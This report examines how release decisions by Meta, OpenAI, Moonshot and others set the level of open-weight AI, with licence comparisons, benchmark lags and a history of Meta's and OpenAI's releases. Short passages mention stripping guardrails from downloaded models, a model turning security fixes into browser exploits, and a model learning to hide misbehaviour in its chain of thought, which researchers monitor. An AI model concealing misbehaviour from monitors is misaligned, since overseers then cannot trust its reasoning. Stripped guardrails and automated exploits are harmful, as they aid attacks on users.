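# How developers' release decisions set the level of open-weight AI

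## Open weights and why a few releases matter

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active at any one moment. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls. Outsiders send it requests and receive answers through an application programming interface (API), but they never get the weights.

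About a dozen organisations, most of them Chinese, produce nearly all of the strongest open-weight models. Each decides model by model whether to publish the weights, and has no general duty to publish the next model because it published the last. One company's decision to stop publishing can therefore lower the level of AI that the public can download, or make no difference, depending on who else is publishing at the time.

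### What a download allows

When a developer offers a model through an API, it sets the price, decides who may buy access, receives every request, and can alter or retire the model. Someone who has the weights can keep one version permanently and run it on machines where no outsider sees the data. They can also fine-tune it (continue training it on their own data), study its inner workings, and, if the licence permits, sell access to it. Amazon (2026) published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1 because, it said, customers wanted this kind of control.

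Users can also strip the safety guardrails from a model they have downloaded, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) pointed out. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model, it can block that ability for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

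Few people can run the largest open-weight models themselves. Even at one byte per weight, K3.1 Pro takes up 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of any single chip. Most users instead buy access from a hosting company that runs the model on its own chips. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists 18 such offers for K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot itself, Databricks and others. So open weights benefit even customers without chips by giving them a choice of sellers.

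A developer survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that more developers used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), but projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla attributes this gap to poor tooling. The most common complaint, from 27% of respondents, was the cost of computing.

### Open source and the range of licences

People often call these models "open source", which is usually an overstatement. Source code is what a programmer needs to rebuild and change a program, and the nearest equivalent for an AI model includes the training data and training code. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Nathan Lambert (2026) uses "open weights" for a trained model that anyone can download and run, and "open source" for one released with enough data and code for someone else to replicate the work. By that standard, the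 open-source models include Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the non-profit institute Ai2, which Lambert helped to build. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the training data.

Few of the best-known models meet the stricter standard. Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition set by the Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the definition of open source since 1998, and none came with the required account of training data. This affects the supply of models because outsiders with only the weights can adapt a model for years, but they have no complete published recipe for training its successor if the developer stops publishing.

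Developers who release weights also choose a licence for them. The permissive MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, both borrowed from software, allow almost any use, including commercial hosting, without payment. Lambert lists DeepSeek's models, Xiaomi's MiMo and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 under MIT, and Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. The Linux Foundation wrote a newer permissive licence, OpenMDW, in 2025 to cover weights, data and code together.

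Other developers write their own terms. Under a revenue-threshold licence, anyone may download the weights, but a company above a set revenue must make a separate agreement. MiniMax sets the threshold for M3 at $20 million a year. Meta's threshold for Muse Spark Open is $20 million a month, and Moonshot has a comparable clause for companies that host Kimi K3. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review of companies above $10 billion. Some licences require products to carry a label such as "Built with Llama", though Lambert says this condition has mostly never stuck. Some forbid particular uses. In its terms for Gemma 1 to 3, Google reserved the right to restrict use remotely.

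Developers move in both directions along this range. Google switched from its own restrictive terms to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4, while Z.ai switched from MIT in June 2026 to a custom licence in August. Much of the custom language has never been tested in court. It probably affects large hosting companies most, since they have revenue to share and lawyers who read contracts, and hardly affects hobbyists or criminals. All of these models count as open-weight, whatever their licence.

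### The open frontier as a maximum

Someone who wants the most capable model that they can hold for themselves needs only one model, the best. The open frontier, meaning the capability of the best open-weight model available at a given date, is therefore a maximum. Let C₁, C₂ and so on up to Cₙ stand for the scores of each developer's best released model on some common test. Then:

open frontier = max(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ)

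If one developer leaves, the frontier falls back to the best of the remaining models:

loss from an exit = open frontier − best score among the other developers

A developer's exit lowers the maximum only if that developer is the sole leader, and the drop equals the size of its lead. If the developer trails or shares first place, the maximum stays the same.

Index points mean little to most people, so it helps to convert them into time. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. If closed models improve by g points a month, a model that scores L points lower matches a level that closed models reached L/g months earlier. Hence:

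months lost = loss in points ÷ monthly progress of the closed frontier

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, which implies that closed models improve by about 8 ÷ 4 = 2 points a month. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading open-weight model is 3 points ahead of the next and its developer stops releasing weights. Losing those 3 points would add 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 months to the lag, increasing it from four months to five and a half.

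The formula leaves out timing and the effects of an exit on other developers. Published weights stay available, so the level of open-weight AI doesn't fall when a company announces its exit. The loss comes when the company keeps its next flagship model closed, and the formula uses today's lead to guess what the lead would have been by then. The formula also holds other developers' scores fixed. Developers study each other's published models and sometimes train on their outputs (distillation), so an exit could slow the others down. It could also bring them customers and money, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

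The loss from several exits can also be larger than the sum of the losses from each exit alone. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that at the end of April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro tied at 54 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 52. The open frontier would have stayed at 54 without either one of the tied models, but would have fallen to 52 without both.

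Which open-weight model is best also depends on the user's hardware. A hospital with a single server needs the best model that fits on that server, so a 2.8-trillion-weight model is of no use to it. A developer such as Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8 27B has about a hundredth as many weights as K3.1 Pro, can therefore matter a lot among smaller models even if it ranks low overall.

### The ranking and the lag in late 2026

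The newest measurement of the lag is from December 3, 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one continuous scale. The index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests on new models. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

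Those lags are as of December 3 and grow daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. At their own releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026. These figures show no clear trend. In *Prediction*, Jamie Dborin had used a plot of the shrinking gap to forecast an open-weight model at the frontier on December 3, 2026, but Raschka counted a lag of 93 days on that date. Epoch AI's average gap widened slightly, from about 3 months and 7 points in October 2025 to 4 months and 8 points in May 2026. All of these figures compare open-weight models with closed models on public sale. Raschka adds that the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, in which case open-weight models are further behind the best existing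 models.

Raschka's dates also provide a rough check on the conversion from points to months. K3.1 Pro and Ergo are 14 points and 84 days apart. The closed frontier rose by at most 45 points in the 177 days before December 3, or about a quarter of a point a day. At that rate, 14 points should take only 55 days. The figures differ because the closed frontier jumps whenever a new model comes out, while the conversion assumes steady progress. Such conversions are probably accurate to within about a month.

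The choice of tests makes a much bigger difference. When K3.1 Pro appeared in October, Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on its Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Simon Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, observed that no open-weight or soon-to-be open-weight model had ever come so close to the top. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the index's tests. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but K3.1 Pro dropped to 46, so the gap grew from 3 points to 12 even though neither model had changed.

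Private questions or held-out answers now account for 60% of the new version of the index, so developers have less chance to train on the tests, knowingly or not. The new version also has more agentic science, in which a model must carry out research tasks by itself in a computer terminal, and there K3.1 Pro scored 34% against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. The totals don't show how much of the wider gap comes from each change. Amazon's figures for Ergo suggest that subject matter accounts for a large share. K3.1 Pro and Ergo both beat Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, a coding test, but on the science tasks Opus 5.5 scored 61% and Ergo 21%. Changes in tests have affected the measured gap before. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, describes how OpenAI's o1 model made the earlier tests too easy, so everyone moved to harder ones, which reset the gap to a different size.

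The scores below are on the new version. The closed-model scores date from October 27. The open-weight scores date from November and appear in Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* (a comparison of open-weight models).

| Model | Developer | Access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | closed | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | open weights | 46 |
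| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | closed | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | open weights | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | open weights | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | open weights | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | open weights | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | open weights | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | open weights | 20 |

On October 27, before Moonshot had published the weights of K3.1 Pro, the best models that anyone could download scored 32, which was 26 points below the leader and also below Claude Haiku 5.5. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot then put the weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. That one company's decision raised the open frontier by 14 points, to 46. Six months earlier, Xiaomi was tied with Moonshot at the top, so Moonshot could have kept its model closed without changing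 the open frontier.

Many open-weight models have similar scores below K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis puts K3.1 Pro at 341 on the Progress Index, slightly above Raschka's figure. Tencent's Hy4 follows at 327, and the next ten entries score between 318 and 324. If any one of the developers of these lower-scoring models stopped releasing open weights, the open frontier would stay where it is, and the next-best model would still be about as good as before.

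The twelve entries come from nine companies, all Chinese. On October 17, Lambert (2026) made the same point more sharply in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Lambert wrote that without two American models released that week, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Beam, from the start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. One company may account for several of those models, so the count overstates the number of independent sources. It was also soon out of date. By November, Inkling 2 Small, from the American start-up Thinking Machines, was within 2 points of DeepSeek's model, and Ergo was released in December.

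Open-weight models can lag further behind in particular fields than general indices suggest. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and about 7 months behind at following the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of 4 to 7 months in cyber, in an analysis that Semafor reported in August. For anyone worried about misuse, the cyber figures are more useful than the overall lag, and they suggest there is somewhat more time to prepare.

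### What a developer gains and what it gives up

Training a flagship model is expensive, and releasing its weights makes it available to everyone, including competitors. Companies still do it for some mix of the following benefits.

- Sales of complements. A complement is a product that people buy more of when another product becomes cheaper. Ergo is free to download, but Amazon also sells access to it through its cloud service Bedrock. Wade Tyler Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, describes a preview of a faster mode, at 2,200 tokens (word fragments) a second against some 400 on the standard service, that runs on Amazon's own chips. Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone, has the plainest motive of this kind.
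- Adoption. Programmers build tools around the models they already use, and some of them later pay for support or for a bigger model. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, seven of them Chinese. That covers only OpenRouter's own traffic. The reward also varies with who is publishing: Lambert finds that Western open-weight models get far more use than Chinese ones of the same size and performance.
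- Other companies' computing power. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 it had to stop taking new subscriptions, because demand had outrun its chips. Jacek Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains why publishing the weights made sense in that position: other organisations could then serve the customers whom Moonshot could not. With a revenue-threshold licence, the developer can ask for a share of what they earn.
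- Talent. Researchers like to do work that others can see and build on. Lambert names a distinctive career path as one of his own reasons for building open models. That is one person's account, and this gain is harder to measure than the others.
- Political standing. Supporters of open models argue that they spread power which would otherwise sit with a few companies, and a developer that publishes can claim some of that credit. It can also attract the opposite charge. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism".

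Against these stand four kinds of cost.

- Lost API revenue. A hosting company that never paid for the training can charge little more than its running costs, so the developer has to compete with cheap copies of its own product. The loss is smaller for a company that earns its money elsewhere, or that has too few chips to serve the demand anyway. It grows as the model gets better, because a model near the frontier is one that customers would have paid well for.
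- Help to rivals. Competitors can examine the weights, fine-tune them into a product of their own, or use the model's outputs to train another. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open tries to limit this by extending its terms to outputs and derived models. Lambert thinks that many users will simply ignore it.
- Misuse. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox, already public but not yet in users' hands, into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A developer can try to reduce the danger in advance, at some price in capability. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro's weights, as Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported. Such measures have to work before publication, since users can undo later whatever they are able to retrain.
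- Legal risk. A court may hold a developer responsible for what others do with its model, or may refuse to enforce the licence on which its revenue share depends. Training data brings a further exposure, because a company that publishes its data also shows copyright holders exactly what it copied. That is likely one reason why so many developers publish weights and so few publish data.

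## Meta: Llama, the closed turn and Muse Spark Open

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. When it started the Llama series of language models in 2023, it had no API business to lose, so one of the largest costs of releasing weights hardly applied to it. In 2026 it started charging for access to its models. It now keeps its flagship model closed and publishes an older, weaker one under a custom licence.

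| Date | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | weights for approved researchers |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | open weights |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | open weights |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | open weights |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | open weights |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | closed |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | closed, with a paid API |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | closed until October |
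| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer 30B | open weights |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | closed |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | open weights |

### Llama and the 2024 case for openness

Meta gave the weights of the first LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them, and only for non-commercial work, so the model wasn't fully open-weight. Within about a week, someone had posted a copy on the message board 4chan. With Llama 2, Meta let anyone except a few very large companies download the weights and use them commercially. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, came out on July 23, 2024, only 71 days behind the closed frontier.

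That day Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build on phones, and he didn't want a rival to have the same power over Meta's AI products. He argued that releasing Llama would help prevent this because outside programmers would write tools for it and chip makers would tune their hardware to it, and Meta could use the results in its own services. Meta had similarly published its server designs, and suppliers standardised on them, which Zuckerberg said saved the company billions of dollars.

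He also argued that openness would do Meta little harm. Meta didn't sell access to its models, so free copies of Llama took nothing from its revenue, whereas free copies of GPT-4 would have hurt OpenAI. He expected competition to stay so close that releasing any one model wouldn't give rivals much advantage. He thought Chinese spies could steal closed weights anyway, so secrecy would mostly keep good models from start-ups and universities.

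Two of these arguments depended on Meta's position at the time. The revenue argument would fail if Meta began to sell access to its models, and the competition argument would weaken if Meta had something its rivals lacked. Zuckerberg had also told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that April that Meta would withhold a model if its abilities were qualitatively different and releasing it seemed irresponsible.

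### Llama 4 and the retreat

On April 5, 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. It also announced Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion weights that it was still training. Maverick initially ranked second on LMArena, a site where visitors choose between answers from two unnamed models. But Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation. The version people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it. *Life After Llama* recounts that critics also alleged that benchmark answers had contaminated the training data. Meta denied training on test answers.

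In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's engineers were struggling to make Behemoth much better than its predecessors. Meta never released it. Meta stopped releasing large open models before it announced any change of policy, because it had no good one to release.

Meta responded by recruiting new people to rebuild its AI work. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and committed hundreds of billions to computing infrastructure.

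In July the New York Times reported that senior people in Wang's new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, had discussed abandoning Behemoth and building a closed model instead. Meta replied that its position on open source hadn't changed. On July 30 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. On a call with investors the same day, he said that some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to use, and that publishing those might mainly help competitors. He still expected Meta to release leading open models. In December Bloomberg reported that Meta's next flagship model might be closed.

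### A closed flagship, then a partial return

Meta launched Muse Spark on April 8, 2026 but did not release its weights. Outside its own apps, Meta offered the model only to selected partners, through a private API preview. Fortune pointed out that this made Muse Spark even more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals, which any developer could pay to use. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark scored 42.8% on a set of difficult health questions, compared with 40.1% for GPT-5.4. Independent tests also showed Meta closing the gap to the leading labs, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*.

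Meta presented the closure as temporary and said it hoped to open later versions. Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). Developers who had built projects on Llama still had reason to worry, because a stated hope did not commit Meta to a release. In July, two years after Zuckerberg's essay, Meta added a paid tier for developers with Muse Spark 1.1 (Hutchinson, *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1*, 2026).

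A month later Meta changed course again. On August 10 Zuckerberg published an essay of more than 6,000 words about AI and who should control it, and Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the release was planned for the next few weeks.

On the same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model that it had distilled from Muse to run on people's own machines. Hugging Face (2026) recommended it for coding, document analysis and personal assistants where privacy matters. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, which is more permissive than the licence of any Llama model.

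Meta released the larger model nine weeks later, on October 15, with *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). By then it had released Muse Spark 1.3 and unveiled Muse Wonder, so the weights it published were no longer those of its best model. Meta kept the letter of its promise, but the delay greatly reduced what it gave away.

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion for each token, and it accepts text, images, audio and video. At one byte per weight it takes up 816 gigabytes, so it fits on two high-end Apple Mac Studio computers, which together have a terabyte of memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need six. Meta worked with Apple to make the two-computer setup possible, two years after Zuckerberg used Apple as his example of a platform owner with too much power.

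The only known difference between the published model and the August version of Muse Spark 1.2 is additional safety training, which Meta gave the open version because people who download it can run it without the guardrails of Meta's own services. Some observers suspected that this training had damaged the model, because it scored below Muse Spark 1.3. Lambert thinks the better comparison is with 1.2, which scored about one point higher than the open model on Artificial Analysis' index. Meta said the model had met its internal thresholds for release and that a full evaluation report would follow. It advised users to add their own guardrails.

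According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), which Meta's engineers wrote, the open model has the same base as Muse Spark 1.3. A base model is the result of the first and usually most expensive stage of training, before developers teach it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Meta therefore held back mainly the later training that went into 1.3. Outsiders can train the open weights further, and Meta supplied software for doing so, but they don't have the data and methods Meta used to turn the same base into 1.3.

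### The Muse licence

Meta wrote a new licence for Muse Spark Open. Its attribution clause requires anyone who builds a product on the model to display the label "Built with Muse Spark Open" (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*). This is easy to do, but few companies obeyed Meta's similar rule for Llama.

The revenue threshold matters more, and accounts of it differ. Lambert puts it at $20 million a month across the entire business of a company that deploys the model, while Riley puts it at $20 million over twelve months and applies it only to companies that sell the model as a hosted service. A hosting company with revenue of $100 million a year, or about $8 million a month, would need a separate agreement with Meta under Riley's account but not Lambert's. The biggest hosts need one under both accounts. Riley says developers who adapt the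 model or build it into their own software pay no fee, and Lambert says the licence permits internal research and applications.

The Llama licences also had a threshold, but it served a different purpose. Llama 3.2's terms required a company to ask Meta for a licence if it had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Only a handful of companies were that large, most of them possible rivals to Meta, and a firm that only rented out Llama owed nothing. The new threshold is based on revenue, which lets Meta seek a share of what hosting companies earn, much as Moonshot does with Kimi K3.

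The use policy prohibits military uses and use in critical infrastructure. The model is therefore not open source in the traditional software sense, because open-source licences may not discriminate between uses. These limits probably deter only companies with legal departments. Meta has also used licence terms to exclude users by region. The Llama 4 licence text kept by ScanCode LicenseDB withheld rights to multimodal models from people and companies based in the European Union. Lambert lists no such exclusion among the restrictions in the Muse licence.

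The last clause extends all these terms to the model's outputs and to anything derived from it. If a start-up has Muse Spark Open write a million worked solutions to programming problems and trains its own small model on them, it may have to put Meta's label on its product, pass on the use policy and monitor its revenue. Lambert considers it unclear whether anyone can safely use the outputs as training data. Meta was more generous in July 2024, when it let developers use Llama 3.1's outputs to improve other language models as long as they put "Llama" in the new model's name. It had forbidden this with Llama 2 and Llama 3.

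This clause is hard to reconcile with the August essay, in which Zuckerberg tried to distinguish Meta from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ars Technica noted that those two companies had lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation. Meta's licence targets some of the same behaviour. Lambert expects Meta to pursue only flagrant violations, but still thinks the complicated terms are an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back.

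### Rank, and the stronger model Meta kept

*Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, and Challenges China* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that Muse Spark Open scored 39 on the version of Artificial Analysis' index in use that week, first among American open-weight models but behind Chinese ones. Lambert placed it above GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Mistral Large 4 scored 38 on the old version of the index and 26 on the new one, so Muse Spark Open would probably score in the high twenties or low thirties on the new version.

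How Muse Spark Open compares with its rivals varies by task. In Meta's own results, it scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of AI agents, against 31.1 for Thinking Machines' Inkling and 27.2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. It also beat every listed rival, including the Chinese models, on MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can work out which of 220 software tools to use and in what order. But it scored 76.4 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, well below Kimi K3's 85 and also behind GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8.

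Meta's claim to the best American open-weight model lasted less than seven weeks, until Amazon published Ergo. Muse Spark Open still mattered to people who prefer or need an American model. Lambert estimated that it and Reflection's Beam together roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. But Meta's release didn't raise the open frontier, because better Chinese weights were already available.

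Muse Wonder could have raised the level of open-weight AI a great deal. AiSeek's automated news summary *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026) reports that Muse Wonder launched on October 12, three days before Muse Spark Open, and that Meta planned to bring it to more features of its consumer agent, starting with paying subscribers. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, wrote that Meta had given no performance data for Muse Wonder, but Lambert had placed it behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and about level with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

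If Lambert is right, keeping Muse Wonder closed had a large effect. In late October, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Gemini 4 Argon 50 on the new version of the index, while the best model anyone could download scored 32. If Meta had published a model in that range, it would have raised the open frontier by 18 to 25 points, compared with the 14 points that Moonshot added a week later with K3.1 Pro. This estimate assumes that Muse Wonder does about as well on the new tests as on the older ones. Even if the estimate is several points too high, Muse Wonder could have taken the lead among open-weight models, but Meta chose to publish a model that was too weak to do so.

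Wang cited security and performance as reasons for the choice. He said Meta generally doesn't open source its most advanced technology, though it wants to keep offering good open alternatives. This accurately describes the Muse models but not the Llama years. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 405B were Meta's best language models when it published them.

### Why Meta turned twice

Competition best explains this record. Meta published Llama while it trailed OpenAI and had much to gain from programmers' attention. It closed Muse Spark when it had nearly caught up. Its next large open-weight release scored 39, when the leading closed model had 58, so rivals could learn little from it. Meta did not release the weights of Muse Wonder, which was close to the top. At the April launch, The Next Web (2026) suspected that Meta had closed Muse Spark to keep design ideas from rivals while it tried to catch up. Zuckerberg's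 July 2025 remark about helping competitors also suggests this motive.

The August promise is harder to explain this way, because Meta was offering its best public model. Meta may have known that better models were nearly ready, in which case it was promising one that would be behind its own best by the time of release. Llama 3.1 405B is also hard to explain, because it was close to the frontier and Meta published it immediately. The most likely difference is that in 2024 Meta had no way to sell such a model, which made a lead over competitors less valuable to it.

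Investors wanted to see a return on the Scale AI deal, the salaries and the data centres, and Meta's shares traded up nearly 7% on the day of the closed launch, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset*. The rise is weak evidence that investors preferred a closed model, because they were also learning that Meta had a competitive model again and might have been just as pleased had it come with weights. Meta's new subscriptions are stronger evidence of the pressure to recover costs. In September it began charging $20 and $100 a month for its Muse agent, and Wang told Axios that the subscriptions would help to cover computing costs.

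But Meta promised weights a month after opening a paid API, so the need for revenue probably did not decide whether it would release them. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* offers a commercial reason for the return to open weights in August: the cost of running AI had surged, businesses wanted control over their models, and selling access by the token looked less attractive. In that market, a company with a weak API business might do better by winning developers with free weights and charging the companies that host the models. The revenue threshold fits that plan. Cost therefore probably influenced the terms of Meta's return, and the decision to withhold Muse Wonder, more than the decision to return at all.

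Much of what Meta said was political. In August, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI, and Fortune (2026) reported that he asked Washington to support American open models, which he presented as an answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot. This position was useful to Meta while the US government was debating its policy on open models. Wang also wanted the centre of open-source AI to remain in the United States, and he welcomed the prospect of Chinese developers using Muse Spark Open.

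Political advantage is a good explanation of why Meta wants to publish some American model, but it doesn't explain Meta's choice of model well. If Meta had mainly wanted to overtake the Chinese open models, it had a better candidate than the one it released. Zuckerberg had also suggested on the podcast *Sources* that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. He may have meant models that a laboratory uses only internally, which would not strictly contradict Meta's practice of selling access to its best models in some form. Still, people can use Muse Wonder only through Meta, which leaves them with the dependence on one company that the August essay warned about.

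Kitson also suggests that Meta was motivated by the EU's AI Act, which exempts some open-source models from documentation duties. That probably explains little here, because the exemption applies only to truly open-source models without systemic risk, and the Muse licence restricts both commercial hosting and use.

Safety is a fourth possible explanation, and the one Meta gives most often. The company gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and accepted a small loss of performance. But Wang's reason for withholding Muse Wonder was about advanced models in general. Without a published result showing that Muse Wonder failed a threshold that Muse Spark Open passed, outsiders can't tell how much safety influenced the decision.

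### What Meta has promised next

Meta's statements about future releases have varied in strength. In April 2026 the company expressed a hope, and Zuckerberg said open models would come but did not name one. In August Meta committed to releasing a specific model and gave an approximate date, but it released the model late. In October Wang said only that Meta wants to keep offering strong open models. As of that month's reports, Meta had not named the next one or given a date.

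Meta could easily release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, since its base is already public and Meta has replaced it at the top of its range. To release Muse Wonder, Meta would have to break the rule that Wang gave for keeping it closed. Judging by 2026, Meta will probably publish its older models once it has something better to sell. That would make it a source of good American open-weight models, but it would seldom have the best open-weight model overall. Meta has not committed to continuing this practice.

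## OpenAI: gpt-oss

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta could give away Llama in 2024 because it didn't sell access to its models. OpenAI does sell access, so a free model may take customers from its paid ones. Both gpt-oss models were weaker than the best models OpenAI was selling, and it doesn't seem to have released a general-purpose successor since.

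### What OpenAI released

Both models are mixtures of experts, a design that splits most of a model's weights into groups ("experts") and uses only a few groups for each token. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts and uses four. This reduces the computation needed for each token, but all the weights still have to fit in memory. OpenAI therefore published them in a compressed format that takes about half a byte per weight. In this format, the larger model's 117 billion weights take up roughly 59 gigabytes and fit on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, instead of the two chips they would need at a full byte per weight.

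| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 117 billion | 21 billion |
| Weights active per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Memory needed | 80 GB | 16 GB |
| Nearest paid OpenAI model in 2025 | o4-mini | o3-mini |

The last row relies on OpenAI's own tests, reported in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). In those tests, the larger model matched or beat o4-mini at competition programming, general problem solving and the use of software tools, and beat it on health questions and competition mathematics. The smaller model matched or beat o3-mini on the same tests. OpenAI had launched o3-mini in January 2025 and o4-mini in April, so it was giving away roughly what it had started selling four to six months earlier. It kept its stronger o3 closed, and launched GPT-5 as a paid product two days after the open release. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in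 years*, pointed out that the company was keeping its most valuable technology to itself.

Neither gpt-oss model is now among the twelve leading open-weight entries on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, and several newer American models have also overtaken them. Even in 2025, OpenAI claimed only that they beat open models of similar size at reasoning. Their main attraction was that they could run on one chip or a laptop, unlike the much larger models from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

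OpenAI also limited the free models to text, and told developers who wanted images, built-in tools or close integration with its platform that the paid API remained the best option. The company described the training data only in general terms. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds a usage policy to the Apache licence.

OpenAI was more open with the models' reasoning. The models show their full chain of thought, the working they write out before answering. OpenAI hadn't trained them to make this text look acceptable, because it believed such training could teach a model to hide misbehaviour. Researchers could therefore use gpt-oss to build and test their own methods for monitoring a model's reasoning.

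### Why a company that sells models gave two away

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had considered something similar three years earlier. Willison (2026) reproduced Altman's October 2022 email to the board, which became public in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman. Altman wanted to beat Stability AI and other companies to releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

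GPT-3 was more than two years old, so a free model at that level would have cost OpenAI little and made it hard for start-ups to charge for an equally good one. The plan clearly shows why a developer might open only models weaker than its paid products. It doesn't prove that Altman had the same motive in 2025. OpenAI also didn't carry out the plan at the time, so hurting new competitors was evidently not enough of a reason by itself.

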